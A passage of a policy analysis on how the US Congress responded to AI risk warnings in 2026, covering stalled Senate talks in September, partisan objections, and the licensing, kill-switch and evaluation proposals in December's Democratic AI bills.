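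The later warnings and hearing may still have won the bill some supporters. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that could not agree on much milder rules. It had not passed by early December, when Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Sanders was still calling for the pause and the ban. He also said AI had become a major issue in the November elections. If he is right, coverage might influence Congress through voters, though only 6 per cent of voters had named AI as a top issue in June.

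### Nineteen days in September

In September 2026 AI quickly got Congress's attention, but members could not agree on what to do. On 10 September, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. A day later, Axios's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described how members had reacted to the warnings from Anthropic employees.

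The coverage then became more pessimistic. On 14 September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that there was no consensus, and Axios' *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year". Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the elections had almost gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Hawley held his hearing the next day, so reporters were covering testimony about rogue agents when a quick law was unlikely.

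The senators disagreed about how to regulate AI as well as whether it was dangerous. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, according to Gold and Wu, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry regulate itself. A senator could therefore believe every warning in the news and still vote against the bill.

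Republican leaders had other objections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected that word but wanted the industry to start by regulating itself. Roll Call also reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the warnings, so intense coverage evidently hadn't made the subject a top priority for them.

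Headlines from that day gave very different impressions of Congress. Solender described a "rare bipartisan moment", while Roll Call reported in its headline that Congress was "far from erecting guardrails". eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) also emphasised the deadlock. All of them were accurate, because one Democrat and one Republican are enough for a bipartisan bill, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

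The warnings helped some members who already had a bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted one he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, to require a kill switch in the most powerful AI models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promoted their FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish their safety plans. The coverage had a modest agenda-setting effect, making members more willing to talk about existing proposals, but most members who heard the warnings first learned of them from news about posts on X, not from testimony.

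### Old proposals in new bills

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. In early December they were already proposing stronger AI bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Tarbell's newsletter Transformer, compares three of them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

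- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original, had not signed on to the new version.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities.

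Many of the remedies in recent bills are familiar from the hearings.

| Remedy | Earlier testimony | Bill | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Altman, May 2023 | MONITOR Act | introduced, December 2026 |
| Kill switch | Russell, July 2023 | Lieu–Moran bill | too little support for a vote, September 2026 |
| Mandatory testing | Dario Amodei, July 2023 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | no vote, September 2026 |
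| Liability for harm by AI agents | Paul Ohm, September 2026 | SAFE AI Act | draft, December 2026 |
| Limits on automated AI research | Daniel Kokotajlo, September 2026 | SAFE AI Act | draft, December 2026 |

The testimony came before the bills, so it may have shaped them, but lawmakers could have picked up similar remedies in many other ways. Think tanks and campaigners publish lists of proposals, and aides consult many of the same experts who testify. Members had also introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). With so many bills, almost any suggestion from a witness would resemble something in one of them.

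To show that coverage influenced lawmakers, a researcher would have to find members who supported a remedy after reading about it, but had not attended the hearing or heard the idea elsewhere. Interviews with aides would be a good start. The researcher could also check whether bills repeat mistakes that appeared only in news reports, which would suggest that the drafters relied on the coverage.

Lawmakers don't simply follow the latest testimony, and licensing is an especially clear example. Altman had dropped the idea by 2025, but it returned to Congress. Hashim and colleagues note that a licence would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing by December, although Trump had dismissed calls for regulation in September. A White House body called the SI Force had also given leading AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Judging the effect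 of the warnings only by the laws Congress passes would miss these changes.

Hashim and colleagues call the new bills "an immensely positive sign", so they are not neutral observers. But they also point out that most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would start in July 2028. Kokotajlo told senators that AI research had about a 50 per cent chance of becoming automated by the end of 2028. A lawmaker who knew of his warning only from a news report that left out the date would have no reason to think that 18 months might be too long.
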